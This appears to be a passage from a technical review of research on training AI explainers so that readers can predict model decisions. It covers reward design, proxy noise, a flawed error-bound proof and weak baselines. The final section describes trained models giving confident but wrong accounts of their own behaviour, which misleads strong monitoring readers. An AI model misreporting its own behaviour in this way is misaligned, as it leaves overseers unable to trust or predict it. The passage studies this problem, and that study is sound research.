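| Sentence | Probability of refusal afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
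| The applicant has a steady job. | 0.20 | -0.10 |
| Her debts come to 45% of her income. | 0.55 | +0.35 |
| The bank's limit is 40%. | 0.90 | +0.35 |

The rewards add up to 0.60, which is the final probability minus the initial one. This is the accuracy gain for a single case, with probabilities in place of right and wrong guesses. A drawback is that the first sentence lowers the explainer's reward because it suggests the opposite decision, even though it is true and the applicant might want to know that her job counted in her favour.

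Yang and colleagues hide the decision from the explainer, which could otherwise get nearly all the reward by stating it. The explainer therefore has to work out the decision itself. In one example from the video game StarCraft II, it first argued that a unit would move east. After training, it argued for north, the unit's actual move. Readers would now predict the move correctly, but mainly because the explainer had become better at predicting it. Readers' accuracy depends on both this skill and clear writing, and can't be used to separate them. The explainer also never has access to the process that produced the move.

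The proxy can also favour the wrong option when the explanation is good. One maths explanation consists of little more than the subtraction 101.25 - 0.25, which gives the right option, 101, but the proxy gave its highest probability to 100. Yang and colleagues therefore train another model on the estimates of three proxies, using only explanations from which the proxies picked the true decision. This model, a rectified flow, turns random noise into a range of plausible estimates, whose average becomes the reward. In the subtraction example, the model correctly favoured 101.

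They evaluated the explanations by giving them to GPT-4o, which had not served as a proxy. The table gives its accuracy on StarCraft moves (SMAC), professional exam questions (MMLU) and maths problems (MathQA).

| Training of the explainer | SMAC | MMLU | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good explanations only | 0.582 | 0.689 | 0.667 |
| Raw proxy reward | 0.640 | 0.703 | 0.694 |
| Reward from the flow model | 0.764 | 0.772 | 0.804 |
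| Reward from the flow model, stated decisions masked | 0.743 | 0.754 | 0.768 |

The flow model beat the raw proxy reward by between 6.9 and 12.4 points. The reader, GPT-4o, and the test questions were the same for both, so GPT-4o's own knowledge can't easily explain the difference. It could still explain much of the overall accuracy, because GPT-4o was never tested without an explanation, and model readers can answer without using the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns. SMAC is the most relevant of the three tasks because its decisions are a trained agent's moves, while the decisions in the other two are the correct answers.

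The last row shows the masking test for leakage. Masking lowered accuracy about as much for the two strongest competing methods as for this one, so this method's lead doesn't come from stating the answer more often. Masking can't remove every clue, though. A good explanation of a maths problem should contain a sum that the reader only has to finish, but a sentence about the advantages of moving towards the top of the map reveals a move north almost as plainly as the word "north".

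### What the error bound assumes

Yang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the flow model. They treat the proxies' rewards as human rewards plus random noise, and they start the flow from noise of a size they choose. Their theorem limits how far the flow's rewards can be from human rewards. One part of the limit depends on how badly the flow fits the proxies' rewards, and the other grows with the gap between the real noise and the chosen noise. The second part disappears if they choose the right amount of noise.

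This assumes that the noise averages zero, so that the proxies' overratings and underratings cancel out. A shared bias toward fluent text would violate the assumption. If every proxy adds 0.1 to the reward of a fluent explanation, the flow model learns the extra 0.1 too, because it has no human rewards to compare it with. A more general bound in the paper's appendix allows for noise with a non-zero average, but it gets looser as that average grows. Noise that averages zero is also less worrying, since training uses the average reward and would cancel much of it anyway.

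The proof also has a gap. One step assumes that the distance between the proxies' rewards and people's is zero, although another result in the same paper gives this distance as proportional to the noise. With the missing term restored, the bound is no better than the one without a flow model. For example, if the chosen noise is exactly right and the flow fits the proxies perfectly, the flow's rewards exactly match the proxies' rewards, including their noise, yet the theorem implies that they don't differ from people's rewards.

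The flow model still improves accuracy, but probably because it makes better use of the wording of explanations than the proxies do, not because it removes noise. When Yang and colleagues removed the layer that lets the flow model use this wording, accuracy fell to 0.662, 0.721 and 0.728, not far above the raw proxy reward. By contrast, changing the variance of the chosen noise tenfold moved accuracy by less than 3 points on every task.

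### An unfair comparison with approval

Yang and colleagues compared training on readers' accuracy with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. Developers often get these pairs from human raters, but here the pairs were model-written arguments for correct and wrong answers. DPO therefore also learned to favour explanations that point to the right answer, so the comparison was not between readers' accuracy and human approval.

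The two methods also differ in that DPO learned from a fixed set of pairs, while Yang and colleagues' explainer was rewarded for explanations it had just written. Any of these differences could have contributed to the explainer's large lead among human readers. Skywork, a reward model trained on general preferences between responses, is a closer stand-in for approval. With explanations from an explainer trained on Skywork's rewards, GPT-4o reached accuracies of 0.692, 0.737 and 0.729, between 3.5 and 7.5 points behind the flow model. But Yang and colleagues had trained Skywork further on their own explanations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of approval either. To isolate it, researchers would need to train two copies of one explainer with the same algorithm, one on people's ratings and the other on people's guesses, and test both on new readers.

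### Later attempts to train for prediction

*Self-CTRL* (2026) also proposes rewarding explanations for how well they help an outside reader predict a model's behaviour. In its example, a model's explanation is that it refuses a request exactly when the request contains the word "bomb". Raters might well mark this explanation down because the policy is poor. But if the explanation is accurate, anyone monitoring the model can use it to predict which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will accept.

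Training doesn't always make explanations more useful for prediction. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), five model readers of varying strength saw a transcript of a model's behaviour, with or without its explanation, and predicted what the model would do on altered inputs. Before training, the explanations didn't help. After training, they helped the weak readers but made the strong ones less accurate, because the trained models made confident, specific but often wrong claims about what would change their behaviour. A developer who tested the explanations only on a weak reader would have concluded that the training had worked.
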